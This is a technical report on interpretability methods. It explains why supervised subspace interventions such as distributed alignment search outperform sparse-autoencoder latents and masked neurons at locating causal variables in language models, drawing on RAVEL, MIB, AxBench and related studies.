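# Why supervised subspace interventions outperform unsupervised sparse dictionaries

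## What a subspace intervention and a sparse dictionary each do

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's outputs by the computations inside it. One common task is localisation, which means finding the part of a model's internal state that holds a quantity the model plausibly works out on the way to an answer, such as the continent of a city or the digit to carry in a sum. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses labelled examples to train a small set of directions for one chosen quantity. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large general-purpose catalogue of directions without labels, by rebuilding the model's internal state, and researchers then search the catalogue for entries that match the quantity. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared the two on the same tasks. DAS performed best, and SAE features did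 no better than the model's individual neurons.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. "Neuron" here means one entry in an activation. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers.

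Most experiments in this field work on the residual stream, a running vector for each token that every layer adds its output to. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which transforms information at one token. Huang and colleagues chose to intervene on the residual stream because it is a bottleneck that the output of both blocks must pass through.

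An activation with d entries is a point in d-dimensional space. A direction is a vector u of length 1, and the dot product u·h measures how far the activation h extends along it. A neuron is a direction in which u has a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. Several directions together span a subspace; two of them, for example, span a plane. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a model stores concepts as directions, so an activation is roughly a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its concept on the current text.

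Researchers look for directions, even though neurons are easier to inspect, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property known as polysemanticity. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, separates two causes of polysemanticity. The milder one is rotation. If two concepts each have their own neuron and the whole arrangement is turned by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both concepts. The two concept directions are still at right angles, and turning the arrangement back recovers everything.

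The other cause is superposition, in which the model holds more concepts than it has dimensions. Some directions must then overlap, so reading one concept picks up interference from others. This interference is manageable if few concepts are active at once. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is active, with value t, the activation's dot products with the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and setting negative numbers to zero recovers the correct values exactly. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the activation is the same as if none were. Superposition motivated early SAE work on language models, including *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024). Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* split one layer of 512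 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

### Causal variables and the interchange intervention

Saying that a model "represents the carry" makes a claim about how it computes, and the claim must be stated so that an experiment can refute it. To do this, researchers write down a causal model, a short step-by-step account of the task whose intermediate quantities are called causal variables. For two-digit addition, Mueller and colleagues use the method taught in school. The units digits determine a carry, which is 1 if they sum to more than 9 and 0 otherwise. The carry and the two tens digits then determine the rest of the answer.

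An interchange intervention tests the claim using a base input, such as 17 + 25, and a counterfactual input, such as 30 + 47. In the causal model, the base has a carry of 1 and gives 42, and the counterfactual has a carry of 0. If we rerun the base with only the carry set to its counterfactual value, the units digit stays 2 and the tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0, so the answer, called the counterfactual label, is 32. In the language model, we run 17 + 25 while setting a chosen part of an activation to the value it takes on 30 + 47. If the model then outputs 32, the chosen part has behaved as the carry should. This method has an advantage over adding noise or zeroing activations because the model really produces the swapped-in values on some input.

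One pair is little evidence, so the test is repeated on many. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the model's output matches the counterfactual label. Mueller and colleagues first discard any pair with an input that the model gets wrong, since a failed swap there would be hard to interpret.

The choice of counterfactuals matters as much as the causal model. In a multiple-choice question, for example, the position of the correct option is easy to confuse with its letter. Suppose the base has options A to D with the fourth correct, and the counterfactual has options P to S with the second correct. Swapping in the counterfactual's position should produce B, the base's own letter in second place, while swapping in its letter should produce Q. If both inputs used the letters A to D, both hypotheses would imply B, and no experiment on that pair could distinguish them.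 The crudest intervention, the whole-vector swap, replaces the entire activation with the counterfactual one and so moves every variable stored there at once.

Facts about entities need a finer score, because the aim is to change one fact without changing the others. In *RAVEL*, the base prompt might ask which continent Paris is in, and the counterfactual prompt might mention Tokyo. After the "continent" feature is swapped, the model should answer Asia, but if the base prompt asks what language people in Paris speak, it should still answer French. *RAVEL* defines the Cause score as the share of interventions after which the target attribute takes the counterfactual city's value. The Isolation score is the share after which a question about another attribute still gets the base city's value, averaged over the other attributes. The Disentangle score is the mean of the two. An intervention that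 does nothing has perfect Isolation and zero Cause, so it scores 50 per cent, and scores near that level deserve little credit.

### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced DAS in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). Earlier methods searched over groups of neurons by brute force, assuming that each variable has its own group. DAS does not make this assumption, and it replaces the search with gradient descent, which reduces error step by step and is also used to train neural networks.

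The experimenter chooses a layer, a token and a number of dimensions k, and starts from a random orthogonal matrix Q, a square matrix whose columns are directions at right angles to one another. Training then repeats the following steps.

1. Run the model on a base and a counterfactual input and record the two activations, b and s.
2. Rotate both into the new coordinates, Qᵀb and Qᵀs.
3. Overwrite the first k coordinates of the base with those of the counterfactual and keep the rest.
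4. Rotate back by multiplying with Q, put the result in place of b, and let the model finish its run.
5. Compute the cross-entropy between the model's output and the counterfactual label, and adjust Q to reduce it.

Cross-entropy here is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the label. If the model gives "32" a probability of 0.1 after the swap, the loss is about 2.3; at 0.9 it is about 0.1. The language model and the causal model stay frozen, and only the rotation changes.

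The first k columns of Q, collected in a matrix U, do all the work, and steps 2 to 4 reduce to one line:

b′ = b + U Uᵀ (s − b)

The product U Uᵀ projects the difference between the two activations onto the subspace, so the intervention leaves the component orthogonal to the subspace unchanged. For a single direction u, the formula is b′ = b + (u·s − u·b) u. Because the intervention uses only the k columns of U, implementations train only those columns, which avoids most of the computation a full rotation would need. Training can take just 100 steps on batches of four examples, as in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026).

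The experimenter has to choose k, and the choices vary widely. Mueller and colleagues used 16 dimensions for the carry and for the position of a correct answer, an eighth of the residual stream for each attribute of a city, and half of it for the answer token. In the *RAVEL* experiments, larger subspaces generally raised Cause and lowered Isolation, as one would expect when a swap replaces more of the activation.

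The original loss rewards only a change in the target variable, so Huang and colleagues added a second term for *RAVEL*. Their multi-task version also swaps the subspace on questions about the other attributes and penalises any departure from the base city's answer. This trains the directions to meet both the Cause and Isolation criteria.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is a small network that takes in an activation x and tries to output the same activation, by way of a middle layer with many more units than x has entries. Those units are its latents. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, give the standard form:

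f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − bₓ) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The first line is the encoder. Each row of Wₑ decides how strongly its latent responds, and the ReLU function sets negative responses to zero, so that a latent is either silent or active to some positive degree. The second line is the decoder, which adds up one column of W_d for each active latent, scaled by the latent's value. Those columns are the dictionary's directions, and the vectors written b are learned offsets. Training minimises, on average over a large body of text,

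‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

where the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction and the second is the sum of the latents' values, weighted by λ. The penalty pushes most latents to zero on any given token. Some SAEs enforce sparsity in a different way and keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents. The SAE that Huang and colleagues trained turned 4,096 numbers into 16,384 latents, with 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each type of entity; Mueller and colleagues took theirs from GemmaScope and LlamaScope, two public collections. Neither the carry nor the continent appears anywhere in this loss.

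To intervene with an SAE, one encodes the base and counterfactual activations, replaces the chosen latents of the base with their counterfactual values, and decodes the result. The reconstruction x̂ never equals x exactly, so if the decoded vector goes straight back into the model, as in *RAVEL*, the intervention also discards the reconstruction error, e = b − b̂, which may hold information the model needs. Chaudhary and Geiger measured the damage in GPT-2 Small by substituting reconstructions without swapping any latents. At an early layer, one SAE preserved 95 per cent of the model's knowledge of cities' countries and continents, and another preserved about half.

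Mueller and colleagues avoid that loss by adding the base input's error back after decoding. With the error restored, the offsets cancel and the swap becomes

b′ = b + Σ (fᵢ(s) − fᵢ(b)) dᵢ

where the sum runs over the chosen latents and dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i. A swap of no latents now leaves the model untouched, as it should. The repair has a price, since any part of the target variable that the SAE failed to encode sits in e and keeps its base value.

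Written this way, the SAE swap looks much like the DAS swap. Both add the difference between two readings to the base activation, along certain directions. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of addition in Llama, accordingly treats both as methods for producing linear features. But DAS reads and writes along the same set of perpendicular directions, whereas an SAE reads with its encoder and writes with its decoder. An SAE also has far more directions than could all be perpendicular to each other.

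### Where the labels enter

An SAE comes with thousands of unlabelled latents, and somebody has to decide which ones to swap for "continent". The usual tool is a learned mask, which papers abbreviate as DBM. It attaches one trainable number mᵢ to each unit and blends the two inputs unit by unit:

fᵢ = (1 − σ(mᵢ/T)) fᵢ(b) + σ(mᵢ/T) fᵢ(s)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The temperature T falls during training, in *MIB* from 1 towards 0.01. With mᵢ = 0.5, the blend starts at 62 per cent counterfactual and ends at almost 100. Gradient descent can therefore adjust a soft setting that gradually becomes a yes-or-no choice. Training uses the same cross-entropy against counterfactual labels as DAS, sometimes with an added penalty on large masks. The mask can only select from units that were fixed before the task was chosen, and cannot alter them.

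Labels can therefore be used both to make the features and to choose among them, and comparisons described as "supervised against unsupervised" often involve labels on both sides. The results table in *RAVEL* lists the SAE as unsupervised, but Huang and colleagues selected its latents by training a linear classifier to predict each attribute and keeping the latents with sufficiently large weights. The classifier picks latents that predict an attribute, unlike a mask, which picks latents whose swap changes the model's answer.

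| Method | What determines the units | What chooses among them |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-vector swap | The activation as it stands | No choice; everything moves |
| Neurons with a learned mask | The network's own axes | Counterfactual labels |
| Principal components with a learned mask | The directions of greatest variance in the activations | Counterfactual labels |
| SAE, as in Huang and colleagues | Reconstruction and sparsity | Attribute labels, through a classifier |
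| SAE, as in Mueller and colleagues | Reconstruction and sparsity | Counterfactual labels, through a learned mask |
| DAS | Counterfactual labels | No separate choice; the experimenter sets k |

The last two rows of the table give the clearest comparison, because both methods use the same labels but only DAS can use them to move the directions. Chaudhary and Geiger also trained a mask together with the DAS rotation, so that training determined how many dimensions to swap.

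### A variable on the diagonal

A model with two neurons is enough to show how moving the directions can help. Suppose it stores four cities and two relevant attributes of each: the continent, Europe or Africa, and the language, French or Portuguese. The activations are (2, 0) for Paris, (0, 2) for Lisbon, (0, −2) for Abidjan and (−2, 0) for Luanda. Later layers get the continent from the sum of the two neurons, which is 2 for Europe and −2 for Africa. They get the language from the first neuron minus the second, which is 2 for French and −2 for Portuguese. The continent therefore lies along the diagonal u = (1, 1)/√2 and the language along the perpendicular diagonal, so the two attributes are rotated relative to the neurons but not in superposition.

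If the base is Paris and the counterfactual is Luanda, swapping only the continent should produce an African city where people speak French.

| What the intervention swaps | New activation | Continent | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2, 0) | Europe | French |
| First neuron | (−2, 0) | Africa | Portuguese |
| Second neuron | (2, 0) | Europe | French |
| Both neurons | (−2, 0) | Africa | Portuguese |
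| The diagonal direction u | (0, −2) | Africa | French |

The last row follows from the one-direction formula. Paris has u·b = √2 and Luanda has u·s = −√2, so u·s − u·b = −2√2. Multiplying this by u gives (−2, −2), and adding that to (2, 0) gives (0, −2), the activation for Abidjan. Each of the four possible masks gets one attribute wrong and scores 50 per cent on the Disentangle measure. A mask weight between 0 and 1 does not help either, because with weight w on the first neuron the activation is (2 − 4w, 0), so the sum and the difference are equal and change sign together.

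DAS still has to find the diagonal. If its trial direction makes an angle θ with the first axis, the Paris–Luanda swap produces the activation (−2 cos 2θ, −2 sin 2θ), which is Luanda at 0 degrees and Abidjan at 45 degrees. This example assumes that the model turns the sum into a probability for each continent through a sigmoid. Training on continent labels from all pairs of the four cities then has its lowest loss at 45 degrees, because errors on either side of the diagonal balance out. Training on the Paris–Luanda pair alone has its lowest loss at 22.5 degrees, where the sum overshoots to −2.83 and the difference is 0, so the continent has changed but the language is undecided. Using a wider range of pairs or adding the second loss term from *RAVEL* corrects this, so the quality of a DAS direction depends on the counterfactuals used to train it.

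Geiger and colleagues introduced the method with a network that has a smaller rotation, of 20 degrees. The network computes whether two inputs are both true, and its two hidden neurons hold the rotated inputs. If the input is "false, true" and the first neuron's value is replaced with its value from "true, true", the output should be "true" under the causal account. But the output unit reaches only −0.26, and it has to exceed zero for the answer to be "true". When the rotation is undone before the swap, the network gives the predicted answer every time. Someone who tested only the individual neurons would have wrongly concluded that the network does not represent its two inputs separately.

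The same geometry applies when the fixed units are latents. A mask over an SAE's latents can swap the continent cleanly if some group of latents spans the diagonal and carries nothing else. If no such group exists, selecting latents better will not create one. Chaudhary and Geiger argue that an SAE could match DAS on GPT-2 Small if its latents spanned the separate linear subspaces that DAS found for a city's country and its continent.

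## What the comparisons found

*RAVEL* (2024), Chaudhary and Geiger's study (2024) and *MIB* (2025) each compared DAS, neurons and SAE latents on the same tests. Scores are not comparable across the studies, because they used different language models and SAEs and chose the latents to swap in different ways. DAS outperformed neurons in all three. The SAE results need more careful interpretation, because the 2024 studies put SAE latents at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to the directions in the dictionary.

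### Facts about entities in Llama2-7B

Huang and colleagues assembled a dataset of 3,552 cities, 928 Nobel laureates, 986 verbs, 563 physical objects and 799 occupations. Each entity has four to six attributes, which for a city are country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. Some attributes depend on one another more than others do. For example, a city's country determines its continent, but knowing its latitude helps little in predicting its longitude. Each entity type has 50 to 150 prompt templates. The counterfactual prompt can be an ordinary Wikipedia sentence that mentions another entity but contains no question about it.

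The benchmark tests generalisation in two ways. The "Entity" setting uses half of the entities for training, a quarter for tuning and a quarter for the final test, so the test entities are new but the templates also appear in training. The "Context" setting splits the templates in the same proportions and uses the same entities throughout. Huang and colleagues tried each method at the last token of the entity's name in each of Llama2-7B's 32 layers and reported its highest test score. The table gives Disentangle scores in per cent, averaged over attributes and entity types.

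| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-vector swap | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components, chosen by a classifier | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE latents, chosen by a classifier | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Masked neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Masked neurons, multi-task | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The adversarial probe learns a subspace whose removal stops a linear classifier from predicting the attribute. It uses attribute labels, but no interventions.

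An intervention that does nothing scores about 50, so that is the baseline for comparison. Ordinary DAS gains about 7 points over it in both settings, while masked neurons gain 2 points on new entities and nothing on new prompts. The SAE falls slightly below 50 in both settings. A whole-vector swap scores lower still because it changes the attributes it should preserve.

The multi-task versions add a loss for those side effects. For a target attribute with n other attributes, the loss is

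L = L_Cause + (1/n) Σ L_Iso

where L_Cause is the cross-entropy against the counterfactual entity's value of the target, and each L_Iso is the cross-entropy against the base entity's value of another attribute after the same swap. Suppose we swap a trial "continent" subspace from Tokyo into Paris. The model now gives "Asia" a probability of 0.9, so L_Cause is only 0.105 and ordinary DAS has little left to improve. Suppose also that the swap has disturbed the language, so that "French" has a probability of 0.1, while the other four attributes keep their correct values with a probability of 0.9. The second term is (2.303 + 4 × 0.105)/5 = 0.545, which brings the total to 0.65. Most of the loss now comes from the language, and gradient descent turns the subspace away from it.

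The extra term raised DAS by 3.6 points on new entities and 8.3 on new prompts, but raised masked neurons by only 1.5 and 4.1. The smaller gain for masked neurons is expected from the example of the diagonal, because a mask can reduce a side effect only by dropping neurons, and each dropped neuron may also carry part of the target.

With ordinary DAS, swapping a city's continent also changed its time zone 62 per cent of the time. Multi-task training made such side effects small, but country and language remained hard to separate, as did latitude and longitude. All five supervised methods had trouble with these same pairs, which suggests that Llama2-7B does not fully separate those attributes at the entity's last token. If so, no method working there could reach 100.

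Separation also depends on depth. For the country attribute, multi-task DAS found subspaces with fairly high Cause scores from layer 8 onwards. The Isolation score rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, where the Disentangle score peaked. Subspaces from earlier layers did not generalise to new entities.

The low SAE score is hard to interpret because the SAE had two disadvantages that the masked neurons did not. A classifier chose its features, and its reconstruction error was discarded. The SAE scored 3.6 points lower than the masked neurons on new entities, which could be due to poor directions, a poor choice among adequate ones, or information lost in reconstruction. The principal components used the same classifier and lost no information, since their transformation is exactly reversible, but they still scored no better than swapping the whole vector.

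### Four public SAEs for GPT-2 Small

Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the classifier with a learned mask, trained in the same way for neurons, SAE latents and DAS dimensions. They narrowed the task to two attributes, a city's country and its continent. Because GPT-2 Small is weak at geography, they began each prompt with five solved examples and kept only cities that the model placed correctly and whose names are a single token. That left 40 cities, or 1,600 ordered pairs for each target attribute. They trained on a random 70 per cent of the pairs and tested on another 20 per cent. To give the SAEs their best chance, they used the same cities in the test pairs as in the training pairs.

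The four SAEs came from three sources. OpenAI's SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents on each token. Joseph Bloom's, released independently, was trained with the standard loss. The two from Apollo, a research organisation, were trained with an added penalty for changes in the language model's output. The table gives Disentangle scores for swaps aimed at the country and at the continent.

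| Features | Country, layer 1 | Continent, layer 1 | Country, layer 5 | Continent, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Neurons | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| Apollo SAEs | 54 and 59 | 52 and 57 | 44 and 44 | 40 and 39 |

DAS leads by more than 20 points in every column. It stays near 95 for the first seven layers, then declines because the model moves information about the city to other tokens. Among the SAEs, only OpenAI's performs about as well as neurons. It is one or two points ahead at layer 1 and two or three behind at layer 5. These differences mean little because the test has about 320 interventions per target, which gives a rate near 50 per cent a standard error of 2.8 points, even before accounting for the repeated use of the same 40 cities.

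The two parts of the neuron scores show how the masks failed. Each mask was close to a trivial option, either swapping everything or swapping nothing. To change the country at layer 1, the mask swapped 89 per cent of the neurons. The country then came out as intended 96 per cent of the time, but the continent kept its value only 46 per cent of the time. To change the continent, the mask swapped 12 per cent of the neurons, which preserved the country in 97 per cent of cases but gave the intended continent in only 48 per cent. Even that 48 per cent may include little real change, because an unaltered answer counts as correct whenever the two cities are on the same continent. For the same reason, doing nothing can score well above 50 on these pairs, so 72 is a weaker result than it seems.

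DAS swapped similar amounts, 76 per cent of its dimensions for the country and 21 per cent for the continent, but both accuracies were above 90 per cent for both targets. The size of the swap therefore cannot explain the difference between DAS and neurons in this experiment, where the two methods swapped different sets of directions.

Damage from reconstruction explains only part of the SAEs' low scores. Bloom's reconstructions lost about half of the model's knowledge at layer 1, so a low score there is expected. OpenAI's lost very little, but its scores were still 21 to 23 points below those of DAS. At layer 5, reconstructions from Apollo's SAEs preserved 61 to 84 per cent of the knowledge, but the SAEs' Disentangle scores were still around 40.

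### The causal-variable track of *MIB*

Mueller and colleagues extended the comparison to newer models and to tasks that require a computation as well as a recalled fact. Their causal-variable track removes both handicaps that SAEs had in *RAVEL*. It selects SAE latents with a learned mask, as it does neurons and principal components, and it keeps the base input's reconstruction error during the swap. A difference between masked neurons and masked SAE latents must therefore come from the units themselves or from how easily gradient descent finds the right mask over them. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, also selects latents with a trained mask in its version of the *RAVEL* task.

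According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), *MIB* uses Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small, and pairs a model with a task only if the model gets at least 75 per cent of the answers right. The multiple-choice questions require no outside knowledge. A typical prompt states that a box is brown, asks for its colour and offers four colours. The *RAVEL* portion covers the country, continent and language of cities.

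Some variables require a more precise swap than others. For one pair of inputs per variable, the table shows the answer a correct swap should produce and the answer that results from swapping in everything from the counterfactual input.

| Variable | Base input | Counterfactual input | Intended answer | Answer if everything moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position | Options A to D, fourth correct | Options P to S, second correct | B | Q |
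| Answer token | Options A to D, fourth correct | Options P to S, second correct | Q | Q |
| Carry | 17 + 25 | 30 + 47 | 32 | 77 |
| Continent | The language spoken in Paris | A sentence about Tokyo | French | Japanese |

For the answer token, the two answers are the same. Near the end of the network, the activation at the last token contains the answer the model is about to give, so replacing the whole vector should be enough to produce Q. The variable doesn't need to be separated from anything else, so no method has much room to do better than another. For the other three variables, replacing the whole vector fails, with one possible exception. Some middle layer might hold the position of the correct answer before the model has looked up the letter at that position, and replacing the whole vector at that layer would correctly produce B.

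DAS was generally the best method in the track. Masked neurons and masked principal components also did well. SAE latents did no better than neurons, except for the continent variable in Gemma-2. Mueller and colleagues describe the SAE results as high in variance. They came close to the best method on some variables and to the worst on others, and some fell below the whole-vector swap.

*MIB* reports both an average over layers and the score at the best layer, and the gap between methods depends on which is used. In an invented case with 24 layers, method A scores 90 per cent in twelve layers and 10 per cent in the rest, while method B scores 90 per cent in six and 10 per cent in the rest. Their averages are 50 and 30 per cent, but both score 90 per cent at their best layer. The average is higher for a method that finds a variable in many layers, including those that also contain other information,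 while the best-layer score shows only whether the method can find the variable somewhere. For the answer token, the gap between DAS and the alternatives is smaller at the best layer, as one would expect if some late layer contains little besides the answer.

| Variable | Where the pattern changes | What limits the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answer token | The methods are close at the best layer | A swap of the whole vector can already succeed |
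| Continent | SAE latents beat neurons on Gemma-2 | One model and one family of SAEs |
| Carry | All methods are near chance on Gemma-2 | No method found the variable, so the ranking is uninformative |

DAS also failed on the carry variable in Gemma-2, so the result does not show a failure specific to SAEs. Too little data is an unlikely cause, since Arad and colleagues list 34,400 training examples for addition. Gemma-2 may add without computing a carry in the form that the causal model assumes, or it may hold the carry at another token or in a form that a 16-dimensional subspace cannot capture. In any of these cases, a difference of a few points between methods on this variable is not evidence about the quality of a dictionary.

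The multiple-choice data have the opposite problem, with 110 training examples, 50 for validation and 50 in each of two test sets, one public and one private. An accuracy of 80 per cent on 50 questions has a standard error of 5.7 points. If two methods at that level were each tested on a separate sample of 50, the difference between them would have a standard error of 8 points. Testing both on the same questions reduces the error somewhat, but a gap of five points is still weak evidence. Chance also tends to inflate the best-layer score, because it is the highest of many noisy scores. At the same accuracy, the standard error is about 1.3 points for the *RAVEL* portion, which has 100,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples, and for the addition task, which has 1,000 examples in each test set. The exception for the continent on Gemma-2 is therefore statistically more reliable than a similar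 exception in the multiple-choice task would be.

The benchmark remains open, and later submissions have improved on DAS with non-linear transformations of the activations.

### Unsupervised features other than SAE latents

Principal components were among the strong methods in *MIB*, although finding them takes no labels, so the lack of labels may not be the only reason SAEs do poorly. *MIB* used a mask to select components. In *RAVEL*, which used a classifier instead, they came last. The two studies also used different models and mostly different tasks, so they do not isolate the effect of the mask, but they make it hard to judge any feature set separately from the method used to search it.

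A newer result makes the same point with a much larger catalogue. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fitted a mixture of factor analysers, a statistical model that divides the space of activations into regions and gives each region its own small set of directions. An activation x in region k has the form

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

where μₖ is the centre of the region, the columns of Wₖ are its local directions, z holds the activation's coordinates along them, and ε is noise. Training maximises the probability that the mixture assigns to observed activations. For a new activation, one first computes the probability Rₖ(x) that it belongs to each region, then its coordinates zₖ within each, and adds up the results:

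x ≈ Σ Rₖ(x) (μₖ + Wₖzₖ)

The centres and local directions have the same role as decoder directions in an SAE. However, a local direction contributes only to the extent that the activation lies in its region, whereas an SAE has one set of directions for the whole space.

Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures without task labels on 100 million activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The mixtures had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten local directions per region. They then learned masks over the resulting units for *MIB*'s multiple-choice and *RAVEL* tasks. The mixtures outperformed large SAEs, did better than masked neurons on five of eight tasks across the two models, and were often competitive with DAS.

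Winning five of eight tasks is modest support for an advantage over neurons. If the two methods were equally good and each task were a fair coin toss, a given method would win at least five tasks 36 per cent of the time. The largest mixtures also offer about 350,000 units to choose from, which may help a mask regardless of the local geometry. The advantage over SAEs matters more for this report's question. A method can form its features without task labels and still approach DAS on some variables, so a complete explanation has to include what is different about sparse dictionaries in particular.

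### What an explanation has to account for

The best-supported finding is that DAS outperforms masked neurons. This holds in Llama2-7B, GPT-2 Small and most of *MIB*, and in the first two it holds even for entities or pairs absent from training. All of the language models are small by current standards, with at most about 8 billion parameters, and nobody in these studies tested whether the margin changes with model size. The evidence also comes from a narrow group of researchers. Atticus Geiger, who introduced DAS with colleagues, is an author of *RAVEL*, the GPT-2 study, *MIB* and *From Directions to Regions*. The data and code are public, but a comparison by researchers who had no part in DAS would strengthen the case.

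The finding that masked SAE latents do no better than masked neurons comes from only a few dictionaries, namely the four for GPT-2 Small and those that *MIB* took from GemmaScope and LlamaScope. *RAVEL*'s own SAE adds little evidence because of how its latents were selected. The four GPT-2 dictionaries scored between about 40 and 73 on the same task, so the result can depend heavily on the choice of SAE. SAE latents can also improve on neurons, as they did for the continent variable on Gemma-2.

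The variation between variables is the least precisely measured finding, because the multiple-choice tests are small and every method failed on the carry variable in Gemma-2. It is also the most useful finding for choosing between explanations. A general defect of SAEs, such as information lost in reconstruction, should hurt performance on every variable that shares an activation with others. The continent result on Gemma-2 does not fit that pattern, so any explanation based on such a defect must also account for why it did not affect this dictionary on this variable.

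## Choosing the wrong latents

The simplest explanation for the gap is that sparse dictionaries contain suitable latents and researchers test the wrong ones. The argument has three premises.

1. For a given concept or variable, the dictionary contains a latent, or a set of latents, whose directions change the model's output in the intended way.
2. Researchers usually choose latents by what activates them, often relying on an automatic description of the texts on which each latent is active.
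3. What activates a latent is a poor guide to what happens when someone edits it.

If all three are true, a low score is due more to the choice of latents than to the dictionary, and choosing better latents should raise the score without retraining. The gap between dictionaries and supervised methods should also close where researchers choose latents by the effect of intervening on them. Most of the evidence that a better choice helps comes from steering, which means adding or fixing a direction in the activations to change what the model writes.

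### AxBench

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with supervised directions, fine-tuning and prompting on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2 2B and 9B, at two layers of each. They took 500 concepts per layer from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists GemmaScope's latents with automatically written descriptions. Each concept was the description of one latent, and they used that latent to test the SAE. The supervised methods learned from 144 examples per concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote half of them to include the concept, and Gemma wrote the other half without special instructions.

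The detection task measures how well a method's readings separate passages that contain the concept from passages that do not. Some of the negative passages use a related word in a different sense. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a random positive passage gets a higher reading than a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

In the steering task, the model answers ordinary instructions while the method adds its direction w, multiplied by a strength α, to the activation at every token. A language model gives each response three grades from 0 to 2, for containing the concept (c), addressing the instruction (i) and reading fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean, 3/(1/c + 1/i + 1/f). Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the whole score 0, so a response that contains the concept but gets a 0 for fluency scores 0 overall. For each concept, Wu and colleagues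 chose the best of 14 strengths on five instructions and reported the score on five others. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by automatic description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen on the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
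| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA fine-tunes the model by training small matrices added to its weights. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it, and the linear probe uses the direction of a trained classifier.

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction w of length 1 for each concept. It reads each token's activation as aᵢ = ReLU(w·hᵢ), takes the average ā of the k highest readings in the text, and intervenes on every token:

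hᵢ′ = hᵢ + ā w

Training adjusts w to minimise

−Σ log P(yₜ) + λ Σ aᵢ

The first sum runs over the tokens of an example response, with probabilities taken after the intervention, and the second runs over the readings outside the top k. Suppose a text of four tokens has readings of 4, 2, 1 and 0, and k is 2. The intervention adds 3w to each activation, and the penalty is λ × 1. The first term favours a direction that makes the model write such responses, and the second limits high readings to a few tokens. Like DAS, ReFT-r1 learns from effects on the output, but it adds a concept to the text instead of swapping a variable's value.

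The two SAE rows differ only in how the latent was chosen. For the second, Wu and colleagues picked the latent with the highest AUROC on the training examples. Detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing 90 per cent of the gap to difference-in-means. The dictionary therefore contained good detectors, but choosing latents by their automatic descriptions had missed them. Steering, however, fell slightly. The linear probe had nearly the best detection score but steered worse than the SAE, so the third premise seems to apply to supervised directions too. Training on outputs does not guarantee good steering either, since a vector trained only to make the positive responses more probable had the lowest steering score, 0.026.

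### Why association does not determine the effect of an edit

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) explains how a latent can predict a behaviour without controlling it. In one example, an activation has two entries that are equal on every natural text, (x, x), but the model's later layers use only the second. The output rises by 1 whenever x rises by 1, so regressing the output on the first entry gives a slope of 1. But adding 1 to the first entry alone does not change the output. We cannot detect this from natural text, because the two entries never differ there.

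What matters for an intervention is its average first-order effect,

α = E[Δ(H)·∇F(H)]

where H is the activation, Δ(H) is the edit and F is an output such as the log-probability of an answer. Guo and colleagues prove that correlations, differences in means and probe weights do not in general determine α, or even its sign, if the edit moves activations in a direction in which natural ones never vary. With access to the model's weights, one gradient computation per prompt is enough to estimate it.

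Averaging over prompts can also give a misleading estimate of a latent's effect. Suppose a latent has the value 4 on one prompt, where the output is insensitive to it, and 0 on another, where the output's sensitivity to it is 1. Multiplying the average value, 2, by the average sensitivity, 0.5, suggests that removing the latent should lower the output by 1, but removing it changes neither output.

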